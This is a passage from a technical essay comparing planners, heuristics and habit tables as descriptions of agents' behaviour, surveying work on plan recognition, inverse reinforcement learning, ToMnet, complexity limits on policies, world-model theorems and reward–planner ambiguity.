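Researchers in *plan recognition*, the task of inferring an agent's goal and plan from some of its actions, faced a similar choice between stored behaviour and a planner. Most early programs compared the observed actions with a library of plans, usually written by hand. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner, a list of candidate goals and a *domain theory*, which states when each action is possible and what it changes.

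The program runs the planner for each candidate goal to find the cost of the lowest-cost plan. It then checks whether any plan with that cost includes the observed actions in order. If one does, the goal can explain the observations. In one example, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". An observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E and later pick up T. The lowest-cost plan for each word has a cost of 14. For "year" and "yeast", any plan that includes the observed actions has a higher cost, so the agent must be spelling "tray".

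This version assumes that agents always follow a cheapest plan. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, dropped that assumption and calculated a probability for each goal. For a goal G and observed actions O, the planner finds the cost c₁ of the cheapest plan that includes O and the cost c₂ of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The odds that an agent with goal G would perform O are then

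exp(−β(c₁ − c₂)),

where β says how strongly agents prefer cheap plans. Bayes' rule turns these odds into probabilities for the goals. Each goal takes two runs of the planner, so a test with 20 candidate words meant solving 40 planning problems.

The planner is particularly useful when agents combine goals. In one test, a computer intruder's possible goals included combinations of up to three attacks on three different servers. A planner can treat each combination as one more goal. Ramírez and Geffner point out that with a library of plans, it isn't always clear when plans for two goals can be combined into a plan for both. The errands in the town were easier to combine because walking to one shop never undoes a visit to another.

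A planner can also reproduce the contents of a plan library. Programmers can translate libraries without cycles into domain theories, but can't in general do the reverse. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) extends the translation to libraries that contain cycles or leave the order of some steps open. These results concern what each form can express, and a translated library may well be longer than the original.

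In the 2009 experiments, the program often didn't need to search for plans. Ramírez and Geffner tested a fast approximation that instead builds one simplified plan per goal and selects the goals whose simplified plans include the most observed actions. In three of the four domains, the goals it selected overlapped with those selected by the exact method by between 78 and 100 per cent. In the fourth, which involved spelling words with blocks, the overlap was between 74 and 94 per cent. The approximation took less than a second per problem, while the exact method took between about 2 and 40 minutes on average. The approximation used the same domain theory as the planner, so most of the knowledge needed to infer these goals was in the description of the world.

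The history of plan recognition is only a loose parallel to what happens in a trained predictor. Engineers chose planners because they could handle new goals without new libraries, and nobody compared how many bits the two descriptions took. Some of the test domains had very few goals. In one, the program had to tell which of two activities a student was doing, and a library might well be shorter than a planner for so few goals.

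### Reward functions as short descriptions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* also uses a goal to explain behaviour, but expresses the goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell give methods for finding a reward function that makes an observed policy optimal. They call the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

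In the town, a reward for reaching the station takes no more bits to state than the destination itself. But the reward predicts turns only when combined with the planner and the map, and the claim that rewards are succinct leaves out the bits needed to describe them.

A reward function can also be longer than the policy it explains. If a walker gives each of the 100 crossings a different value and we record each value in 8 bits, the reward function takes 800 bits, four times as many as the habit table. Ng and Russell's method includes a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours functions with rewards in only a few states. The reward functions it produces are therefore succinct partly because of the penalty, and we can't assume that every agent's preferences are succinct.

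At the other extreme, we can invent a reward function that any given system maximizes. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap maximizes a reward function that gives 1 for behaving like a bottle cap and 0 for anything else. For a walker, such a reward function would have to contain the whole habit table, so it couldn't save any bits.

Many reward functions fit the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any walker and takes almost no bits to state. But it doesn't shorten the walker's description in a two-part code, because it doesn't predict the turns, and each turn still takes 2 bits. Description length can't distinguish between two reward functions of similar length that predict the same turns.

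This ambiguity limits the claim that rewards are transferable. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how agents choose, a reward function learned in one environment may lead to the wrong policy in another where actions have different effects. Even when the two environments are very similar, there is no general guarantee that the reward will transfer. For example, a reward for reaching the station fits the same walks as a penalty for every turn that departs from the shortest routes on today's map, but the two can lead to different turns after a street closes. A shared planner can therefore handle a new destination in a familiar town, but a goal inferred in one town may give poor predictions in another.

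### A network that learned to predict new agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Rabinowitz and colleagues, is an early attempt to have a neural network, ToMnet, learn to model many agents instead of giving it a planner. One part of ToMnet condenses an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, called the agent's *embedding*. Another part combines the embedding with the current situation to predict what the agent will do. All the agents share the network's weights, but each has its own embedding, just as walkers in the town share a planner but have their own destinations.

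Rabinowitz and colleagues trained versions of ToMnet on several populations of agents in small grid mazes. Agents in one population had no goals and moved at random, with fixed probabilities for each move. ToMnet learned to estimate these probabilities from an agent's past moves, in a way close to the ideal Bayesian calculation.

In another population, the agents calculated the best path to one of four objects. Each agent strongly preferred one object and received a small penalty for each step. Given one run by an unfamiliar agent, ToMnet could predict its next move in a new maze, which object it would take and which positions it would visit. In a further experiment, a fifth of the agents received a much larger penalty per step and usually went for the nearest object. ToMnet predicted that an agent that had travelled to a distant object would do so again, and that one that had taken the nearest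 object would take the nearest one in the new maze.

The most varied population consisted of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some couldn't see the maze but had memory, some could see part of it but had no memory, and some had both. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents, ten for each combination of three types and four preferred objects, and tested it on 120 more. ToMnet inferred an agent's type from its past behaviour. For example, it predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn.

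When Rabinowitz and colleagues penalized the amount of information in the embedding, the embeddings of the agents without memory formed two groups. Agents in one group followed walls on the right and agents in the other followed them on the left, which the researchers hadn't known. The penalty is much like penalizing the number of bits used to describe each agent, and here it revealed a difference in method as well as differences in goals.

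These results show that one network can share a great deal across agents, but they don't show that ToMnet plans. The 120 test agents were new, but they had the same four possible preferences as the training agents. Most of the variety came from the mazes. A habit table for one maze is useless in another, which favours a rule that takes the maze and the preferred object as inputs. But such a rule can be a goal-conditioned heuristic rather than a planner. The mazes for the planning agents had at most four walls, so "go towards the preferred object and around any wall in the way" would probably predict most moves.

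ToMnet's prediction network had a five-layer main body, which might be enough for a heuristic or for a few steps of a planning calculation. Rabinowitz and colleagues examined how the embeddings separated agents, and in simple cases they could read an agent's preferred object from its embedding, but they didn't test whether the network compared routes. The short programs that Jha and colleagues used to predict agents are easier to check, since a reader can see whether a program contains a search.

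## How the depth of planning changes the result

A wider variety of goals favours any description that takes a goal as input. A planner and a goal-conditioned heuristic use the same number of bits to state each goal, so extra goals don't favour one over the other unless the heuristic gets some moves wrong. The heuristic is most likely to do so when the right move depends on what lies several steps ahead. An agent's *planning depth* is the number of steps ahead on which its choice depends.

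### A rule that looks one step ahead

In the town of 100 crossings, a predictor might use the greedy rule "move closer to the goal", measuring distance as if there were no walls. We allow this rule 300 bits, including a way to break ties. The planner and its map take 1,600 bits. If the town has no walls, the rule predicts every turn using 1,300 fewer bits than the planner and map, however many goals there are.

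A long wall can force a walker to move away from the goal for a while, and there the rule fails. Suppose it gives the wrong move at 20 crossings for each goal. The predictor can store the right moves as exceptions. Each exception names one of 100 crossings and one of the three other moves, which takes log₂ 100 + log₂ 3 ≈ 8.23 bits, so 20 exceptions take about 165 bits per goal. If the heuristic takes H bits and needs E exceptions per goal at c bits each, the planner gives a shorter description than the heuristic when

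G > (P − H) / (E × c).

Here the right-hand side is 1,300 / 164.6, or about 7.9, so the shared planner takes fewer bits than separate habits once there are at least 8 goals. With only three exceptions per goal, the threshold would be 53 goals.

At 8 goals, however, separate habit tables take the fewest bits, with 1,600 against 1,653 for the planner and 1,670 for the heuristic. With 20 exceptions, the heuristic takes 171 bits per goal, only 29 fewer than a habit table's 200, and it is never the shortest of the three for any number of goals. But the order of the exceptions doesn't matter, so the predictor can encode them as a set, which reduces them from 165 bits per goal to about 101. The heuristic is then the shortest description for 4 to 12 goals, and the planner is the shortest for 13 or more.

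Greater depth adds almost nothing to the planner's description, but it increases the running time. A program that looks 30 steps ahead can differ by a single number from one that looks 3 steps ahead. With four possible moves at each step, however, there are 64 sequences of 3 moves and more than a quintillion sequences of 30. In a small town with only 100 crossings, the planner can avoid most of this work by recording the best route to each crossing as it finds it, but many other problems have far too many states for that.

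### Deep play from a short rule

Some choices depend on events far ahead but still follow a simple rule. In Nim, two players take turns choosing a heap and removing one or more objects from it. In the normal version, the player who takes the last object wins. With ten heaps of up to 1,023 objects each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible positions, and a game can last more than 10,000 moves. A player who relied on search alone would have to look ahead to the end of the game.

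Charles Bouton published a much easier method in 1901. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. A winning move makes every count even. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary forms are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd count. Taking two objects from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which makes every count even. The opponent's next move changes one heap and makes at least one count odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. If every count is even at the start of a player's turn, that player has no winning move against perfect play.

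The rule can also take a goal as input. In another version of Nim, the player who takes the last object loses. The best moves are the same until a move would leave only heaps of one object. The player should then leave an odd number of such heaps instead of an even number. One bit for the goal and one extra clause in the rule cover both versions, so a predictor of expert Nim players doesn't need a planner.

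A short rule may still be hard for a network to learn. *Impartial Games* (2022) trained networks to play Nim using the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The networks had difficulty learning the game, and changing the training settings did little to help. The paper connects this difficulty with *parity* (whether a count is odd or even), which is hard for neural networks to learn. A trained predictor of Nim players might therefore learn something longer than Bouton's rule.

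In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) construct another problem with simple moves and a distant outcome. An agent works through a logic circuit by choosing one gate at a time to evaluate, and receives a reward if the last gate outputs 1. The best policy is simple, because the agent only has to evaluate gates whose inputs are ready, but predicting the reward requires evaluating the whole circuit. That prediction task is *P-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and most researchers think parallel computation can't speed such problems up much.

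*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes problems with simple rules in which no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute the value of every position. This result has limited relevance here because a predictor of actions has to predict only the moves, and the best moves in such a problem might still follow a short rule. A planner can save bits over heuristics only if no short rule summarizes the results of the search.

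### Problems with no short policy

Feng and Zhong also give an example where the first move requires a search. An agent sees a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. It can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one by one and receive a reward of 1 if the formula comes out true and nothing if it comes out false. The agent should carry on only if at least one of the 2ⁿ possible settings makes the formula true. Deciding this is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every formula. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can easily represent the rules of the problem but, under standard conjectures, can't represent the best policy.

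*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proves a stronger result. It considers decision problems whose states consist of many on/off variables, where the next value of each variable depends on the agent's action and only a few of the current values. Such a problem has a compact description. For example, if there are 100 variables, each depends on five others, and the agent has two possible actions, then 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 probabilities describe how the world changes. A habit table would need an entry for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ states.

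Researchers already knew that it is hard to compute the best policy from a description of this kind. But each problem might still have a short policy that is hard to find. For example, it may take a very long time to find a way to colour the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two connected nodes match, but writing down such a colouring for 100 nodes takes only about 159 bits.

Allender and colleagues show that some problems don't even have a short policy if PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size logic circuits can solve, with a different circuit allowed for each input length. The assumption is unproven but standard in complexity theory, and it is weaker than the common assumption that polynomial-size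 circuits can't solve every problem in NP.

Under this assumption, there is a family of compactly described problems, one for each size n, for which even a policy far from optimal can require a large circuit. For any polynomials s(n) and a(n), there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size s(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/a(n) of the best possible expected reward.

The proof uses a game in which a verifier, Arthur, questions a prover, Merlin. Arthur can flip coins but has limited computing power. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is yes. Earlier work showed that such games can settle every problem in PSPACE.

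Allender and colleagues turn the game into a decision problem. The state is the contents of Arthur's memory, the agent's actions are Merlin's replies, and the agent receives a reward if Arthur accepts. Each bit of Arthur's memory depends on only a few bits from the step before, so the problem has a compact description. If a small circuit could play Merlin's part well, we could connect it to a simulation of Arthur and get a small circuit for any PSPACE problem, which the assumption rules out.

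### Why a planner in a network fails too

If we counted only the bits needed to state the program, a planner would easily be the best choice for these problems. The world has a short description, and so does a routine that tries every course of action and returns the best one. Together they make a short program for the optimal policy, while every habit table or heuristic that plays well is enormous.

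But the program takes far too long to run. A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of computation for each prediction, and we can write that computation as a circuit about as large as the network. A planner inside the network is part of this circuit, so it is also a succinct policy. Where no succinct policy does well, the planner fails along with the heuristics. Running the network several times doesn't help, because a polynomial number of runs still adds up to a circuit of polynomial size.

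The theorem of Allender and colleagues shows that a policy with a very short program may have no small circuit, not that a network predicts better if it plans. The planner saves bits by taking longer to run, so a predictor can make that trade only to the extent that it has time available.

### Counting the pieces of a policy

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) gives a numerical example of this trade-off. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. Action 0 doubles the number and drops any whole part. Action 1 does the same but also adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the number is at least one half, minus a small penalty for using action 1.

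Doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place to the left, and the number is at least one half when its first digit is 1. Adding 2⁻ᴴ flips digit H of the new number (and may carry into the digits before it). After H − 1 more shifts, this digit reaches first place and affects the reward. The agent should therefore choose action 1 if digit H + 1 of the current number is 0, and action 0 otherwise. With H = 3 and a state of 0.1010 in binary, the fourth digit is 0, so the agent chooses action 1. The next state is 0.011 instead of 0.010, and the added 1 produces a reward two steps after that.

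The graph of each action's effect has at most three straight pieces. The best policy switches between the two actions so often that it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or 2,048 when H is 10. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy made of straight pieces needs exponentially many of them to earn even 92 per cent of the best possible reward. A network with a fixed number of layers would therefore need exponentially many neurons.

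A partial planner needs fewer pieces. It looks k steps ahead and then uses a stored function to estimate the value of the state it has reached. Dong and colleagues prove that a function with 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces is then enough for optimal play. If the planner simply tries every sequence of k actions, each extra step halves the number of pieces and doubles the running time. For H = 10:

| Steps of planning (k) | Pieces in the stored function | Action sequences to try |
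|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 4 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

They also generated problems at random to check whether complicated policies appear without special design. Each action's effect had at most four pieces, and the agent planned for 10 steps. Among 1,000 fully random problems, 8.6 per cent had best policies with more than 100 pieces. In a second group, they chose the actions' effects to fluctuate more, and 68.7 per cent of the policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

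One problem from the second group has a best policy with 765 pieces. A standard learning method without planning did not come close to the best reward on this problem, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million training runs. Adding three steps of planning with a learned model of the world made its play nearly optimal.

However, the number of pieces is a poor measure of description length. In the designed problem, the best policy reads one binary digit, so a very short program can state it, just as Bouton's rule briefly states the best play in Nim. Feng and Zhong also object that counting pieces is not rigorous and doesn't apply to functions in general. For the random problems, nobody has shown that planners are the only short programs for the policies.

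The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker still. Dong and colleagues looked for complicated policies in several simulated robotics tasks, such as controlling a humanoid body and turning a cube in a robotic hand. In every case, a large enough network without a planner could match the best known performance, though planning did help the networks learn from less data. So these tasks give no examples of policies that only a planner can represent, but a policy that fits in a large network could still take many more bits to describe than a planner.

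### The agents have limits as well

Theorems about optimal policies apply to a predictor only if the agents it predicts choose optimally. People can't search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities before making a move. They use procedures that run in limited time, so their behaviour has a description no larger than those procedures and the knowledge they draw on. Some problems may be impossible for any small circuit to solve well, but no record of human decisions contains optimal solutions to all of them.

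A predictor needs only as much planning depth as the agents have. If the town's walkers look just a few crossings ahead, they will sometimes walk up to a long wall before turning, as the greedy rule predicts. Suppose this reduces the rule's errors from 20 per goal to 10. At 8.23 bits per error, the planner would then need 16 goals to beat the rule instead of 8. A planner that always finds the shortest route would also make errors about these walkers, unless we use a few more bits to limit its depth.

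Agents can also use the results of searches that others carried out long before. A chess player may open from memory with a line that other players worked out over many years. A predictor has no time to repeat this analysis for every move, so it has to store the line too. Deep search by agents, or by the people who taught them, can therefore give a predictor more habits to store instead of making a planner more useful. A similar problem arises with text, where an author may have spent an hour on an answer that a network has to predict in a limited number of serial steps.

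### World models without planners

Even if deep goals don't always require a planner, they might require a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for an agent that can see the full state of a finite world and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the bakery, then the bridge", or a choice between several sequences. The *goal depth*, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in any one sequence. It differs from planning depth because a single sub-goal may take many steps.

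The agent doesn't have to be optimal. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate, a measure of regret. Let p be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The theorem shows that we can work out an estimate p̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

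|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5, the bound has the following values:

| Goal depth (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The bound shrinks with the square root of the goal depth. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on goals of depth 1,000 must still encode an accurate model of the world.

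The proof uses bets offered to the agent. Suppose walkers get across a drawbridge in the town on 70 per cent of attempts. The agent can turn left to bet that it will get across on at most k of its next 10 attempts, or right to bet on more than k. An optimal agent turns right when k is 6, because seven or more successes have a probability of 0.65. It turns left when k is 7, because seven or fewer have a probability of 0.62. From the value of k at which the agent switches, we can infer that the success rate is about 70 per cent. A less capable agent may choose wrongly when the two probabilities are close, which makes the switching point less clear, but bets over more attempts make the estimate more precise.

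The result requires goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after the next action" while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't perform well on every goal at every depth if it chooses each action deterministically from the goal and current state. Its failure rate will exceed any given level below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal, because small errors compound. If each sub-goal reduces an agent's chance of success by 1 per cent relative to the best agent, then after 100 sub-goals its chance is only 37 per cent of the best agent's.

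Lu and colleagues look at one transition at a time and require good performance only on goals that test it. An agent may then have an accurate model of the streets around the station and a poor one of the rest of the town. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 10, Lu and colleagues' bound on the error is 0.09, compared with 0.25 in the original theorem. Richens and colleagues found that their method could work even when an agent did not meet the performance requirement. In a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n.

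None of this shows that the agent runs a planner. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not how the agent uses it. In the drawbridge example, an agent could store the right first turn for each bet and a habitual route back to the bridge. We could still recover the probability from its choices, even though it never compared courses of action.

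In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their world. He notes that the goals central to the proof test whether an agent can judge which of two events is more likely, and don't require it to move around intelligently. The Manhattan network that Beckmann and colleagues examined, with its goal compass, is a practical example of a map without a planner.

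The theorem affects the comparison in bits because a predictor that gives an agent's moves for every goal contains that agent's policy. If it predicts capable agents accurately over deep enough goals, we could recover an approximate map from its predictions. A heuristic with exceptions must then encode much the same information about the world as a planner, even if that information is scattered among the exceptions. If the predictor in the town already has the map, the planner adds only 1,420 bits, against 300 for the greedy rule. With 20 exceptions per goal at 8.23 bits each, that lowers the break-even point from 8 goals to 7. The map may also let the rule avoid some of its errors, and the planner would then need more goals to make up the 1,120-bit difference.

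## When agents depart from planning

Most of the walkers in the town have taken shortest routes so far. Real people also follow habits, misjudge distances and miss turnings. If a predictor describes such people with a planner, it has to store corrections for the crossings where the planner's prediction is wrong, and each correction reduces the saving in bits.

### Exceptions for each walker

Suppose a walker always turns left at the bakery, even when the shortest route goes straight on. The predictor can keep the planner and store the left turn as an exception, which takes 8.23 bits, as before. With E exceptions per walker, the planner takes fewer bits than separate habit tables when the number of walkers, N, satisfies

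N > 1,600 / (193.36 − 8.23 × E).

| Exceptions per walker | Bits saved per walker | Walkers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 193 | 9 |
| 5 | 152 | 11 |
| 10 | 111 | 15 |
| 15 | 70 | 23 |
| 20 | 29 | 56 |
| 23 | 4 | 391 |
| 24 or more | none | the planner never wins |

With 24 exceptions, a walker's destination and exceptions take 204 bits, more than the 200-bit table they replace, so adding walkers can't help.

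The limit of 24 exceptions depends on how the predictor encodes them. If it encodes them as an unordered set, ten exceptions take about 60 bits instead of 82, and the planner breaks even at 12 walkers instead of 15. With 24 exceptions, it breaks even at 21 walkers, and if walkers depart from the planner at half of all crossings, it breaks even at 91. Once departures reach about two thirds of crossings, separate habits take fewer bits no matter how many walkers there are. Someone who chose every move at random would depart from the planner at three quarters of crossings.

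Storing an exception saves bits only if the walker does the same thing again. Neither a stored exception nor a habit table can predict random wrong turns. The planner and the habit table both need about the same number of extra bits to record these turns, and that number grows with the data, so random slips hardly affect the choice between them. Personal habits also have little effect on the choice between a planner and a goal-conditioned heuristic, since both usually need the same exceptions.

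### Biases that everyone shares

People often depart from the best plan in similar ways, and the predictor can then store the departure once. Suppose everyone in the town overestimates the length of steep streets, and this changes their moves at an average of ten crossings each. If the predictor stores every exception separately, describing 100 walkers takes 10,493 bits. It could instead make the planner treat steep streets as twice as long. Marking the steep streets takes 180 bits, and we allow 20 more for the rule. The total for 100 walkers is then 2,464 bits, and the planner breaks even at 10 walkers instead of 15.

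Some well-known biases can be modelled with small changes to a planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated five of them by modifying a standard planning algorithm. A myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead. An overconfident agent overestimates the chance of a move's most likely outcome, so it takes short routes past dangerous squares. An underconfident agent makes wide detours around dangers it would probably never meet. A naive agent overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't foresee giving in to them, so it sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way. A sophisticated agent has the same preference but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

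If walkers have different biases, the predictor can store all five modifications and record which one each walker has, if any. Each walker's record takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, fewer than are needed to store a single exception.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

A walker who overestimates how steep streets are may take the same routes as one who judges them correctly but dislikes climbing. We can describe both walkers with a biased planner and a simple goal, or with an accurate planner and a goal that includes avoiding hills, and we can't tell from their routes which description is better.

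*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any R and π, there is a planner that makes them compatible, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return π. So if we know nothing about how an agent plans, we can't rule out any reward function by observing its behaviour.

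A preference for short descriptions might seem to solve this problem, since most of these combinations look contrived. But three of the most contrived ones are also very simple:

- An indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
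- A reversed greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the one above.

The indifferent planner encodes all the behaviour, so the goal explains none of it. In the other two pairs, the reward function encodes all the behaviour.

To prove that such pairs are simple, Armstrong and Mindermann start with the shortest program that describes any compatible pair, which is K bits long. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function gives a description of the policy π. Another short instruction turns π into an indifferent planner ("ignore the reward and return this policy"), and a reward of zero takes almost no bits to state. The indifferent pair therefore takes at most K + c bits, where c is the length of the added instructions. The other two pairs need slightly different instructions. Since no compatible pair takes fewer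 than K bits, all three are within c bits of the minimum.

The constant c is small in any ordinary programming language, though one could design a language in which it is large. Describing one walker in the town takes 1,607 bits with the planner, map and destination. An indifferent planner that contains the walker's habit table takes 200 bits plus a few for the instructions, so for a single walker the contrived description is much shorter than the sensible one.

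We can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite either. A walker who plans to maximize a reward for reaching the station takes the same routes as one who plans to minimize a reward for staying away from it. The second description needs only two extra minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible split takes longer to describe than the contrived ones, because a full account of human irrationality needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete description would have to include the size of such effects. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so choosing one split requires information that isn't in the behaviour. These are reasons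 to expect a long description, but nobody has measured its length. A predictor of many people also needs to store the details of a common bias only once.

Counting running time doesn't remove the contrived pairs, because an indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy inside it, while a real planner has to search. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex. This excludes the three pairs above, but not a combination that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

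All compatible pairs predict the same actions, so a predictor loses no bits by storing the wrong one. The ambiguity does matter to anyone trying to learn what the agents want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem implying that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Looking inside the agent can sometimes settle the question. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in poker, perhaps to win money or perhaps to flatter Bob by letting him win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. We could tell the programs apart by reading them, provided the variable names mean what they seem to mean.

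### Whether many agents remove the ambiguity

A large population seems to make the contrived descriptions much longer. The walkers can't all share an indifferent planner, because it would give them all the same moves. A shared greedy planner would work, but only if each walker's reward function listed the right move at every crossing. For 100 walkers with 100 destinations, these lists take 20,000 bits, while the shortest-route planner, the map and the destinations together take 2,264.

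However, this comparison assumes that the reward functions can't share code. If they can, the predictor can move the map and search routine from the planner into the rewards. Each reward function then gives 1 for the next step on the shortest route to the walker's destination and 0 for any other step. The map and search routine still appear only once, so the total is again about 2,264 bits, plus a few for the greedy planner. The predictor does the same calculation in both cases and only changes which parts it labels "planner" and "reward". Reversing all the signs also works as well for 100 walkers as for one.

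Shah and colleagues tested the idea of a shared planner. They gave a learner thousands of policies from the same simulated agent, each for a different small maze with different rewards. This is much like observing many agents who plan in the same way but have different goals. The learner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network designed to approximate a planning calculation. It took a maze and a set of rewards as input and returned a policy. The learner could fit the planner by adjusting the network's weights and fit the goals by adjusting the rewards.

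They had to assume that the agent planned in the same way in similar mazes. This was not enough, because an agent that maximizes one reward behaves like an agent that minimizes its negative. They therefore added a second assumption, in two alternative versions:

- The learner knows the true rewards in some of the mazes. It learned the planner from 7,000 such mazes and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
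- The agent plans almost optimally. The network first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the observed policies.

The tests covered twelve kinds of agent: an optimal one, the five biased ones and noisy versions of all six. Shah and colleagues measured how much true reward one could earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards. They also measured how well the learned planner and rewards predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed. The averages over the twelve kinds are:

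| Source of the planner | Share of the maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates an optimal agent | 67% | 59% |
| Imitates a noisy agent that prefers better moves | 80% | 59% |
| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86% | 61% |
| Learned with the rewards, from an arbitrary start | 3% | 69% |

Learning the planner gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming a fixed kind of agent. But when the learner had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal starting point, the rewards it inferred were almost useless. That learner still predicted moves best for all twelve kinds of agent, and its combination of planner and rewards predicted behaviour well even in mazes with new walls. So a predictor may share one planner across many agents and represent "goals" that don't correspond to what the agents want.

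Using a network as the planner also reduced accuracy. For an optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98 per cent of the maximum reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards recovered 87 per cent. Although the exact algorithm assumed an optimal agent, it also did better than that network for all five biased agents without noise. For some noisy agents, it recovered only 9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach would need better trainable planners. All their agents were simulated, and real people may plan differently in different situations.

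### Short programs for routines

Some behaviour involves no planning, not even biased planning. Jha and colleagues begin with the example of someone at a crossing who waits for the green light and then walks. An observer can predict this without knowing where the person is going.

ROTE predicts agents' moves using programs written by a language model. It weights each program by the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, multiplied by the probability that the program assigns to the observed moves. Each program assigns probability 1 − ε to one move, and the other moves share the remaining ε. ROTE then predicts the next move by a weighted vote of the programs.

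These weights amount to a two-part code. The first probability determines the length of the program, and the second determines the length of the encoded moves. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible moves, each move the program predicts correctly takes 0.15 bits to encode, and each departure from the program takes 5.6 bits.

The ten scripted agents moved around a 10 by 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. Seven followed simple routines, such as patrolling the edge clockwise or moving in an L shape. The other three used A*, a standard search algorithm, for tasks such as carrying a green block to a corner. Jha and colleagues recorded 100 runs of 50 steps for each agent. They also asked ten people to act out the same ten scripts. In a household simulator, the researchers predicted which of 19 actions an agent controlled by a language model would choose next.

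Besides ROTE, they tested a language model that guessed moves directly and AutoToM, an *inverse planning* method, which predicts actions from inferred beliefs and goals. With the best settings for each method, the percentages of correct predictions were:

| Agents | Programs (ROTE) | Direct guesses | Inverse planning | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several moves ahead | 52 | 34 | 20 | 17 |
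| People acting out scripts, several moves ahead | 33 | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Household agents, next action | 54 | 33 | 5 | 5 |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than *behaviour cloning*, in which a neural network learns to copy recorded actions, in all three settings.

This is good evidence that short programs can predict routines from a brief record, but weak evidence against planners. The researchers wrote the scripted agents by hand as programs, and the people were following descriptions of those programs, so the test suited a method that looks for programs. The inverse planning method did no better than random guessing in two of the three settings. It also got nothing right with two of the three language models tested, so it may have failed for technical reasons. A program can also contain a planner, as the three agents that used A* did.

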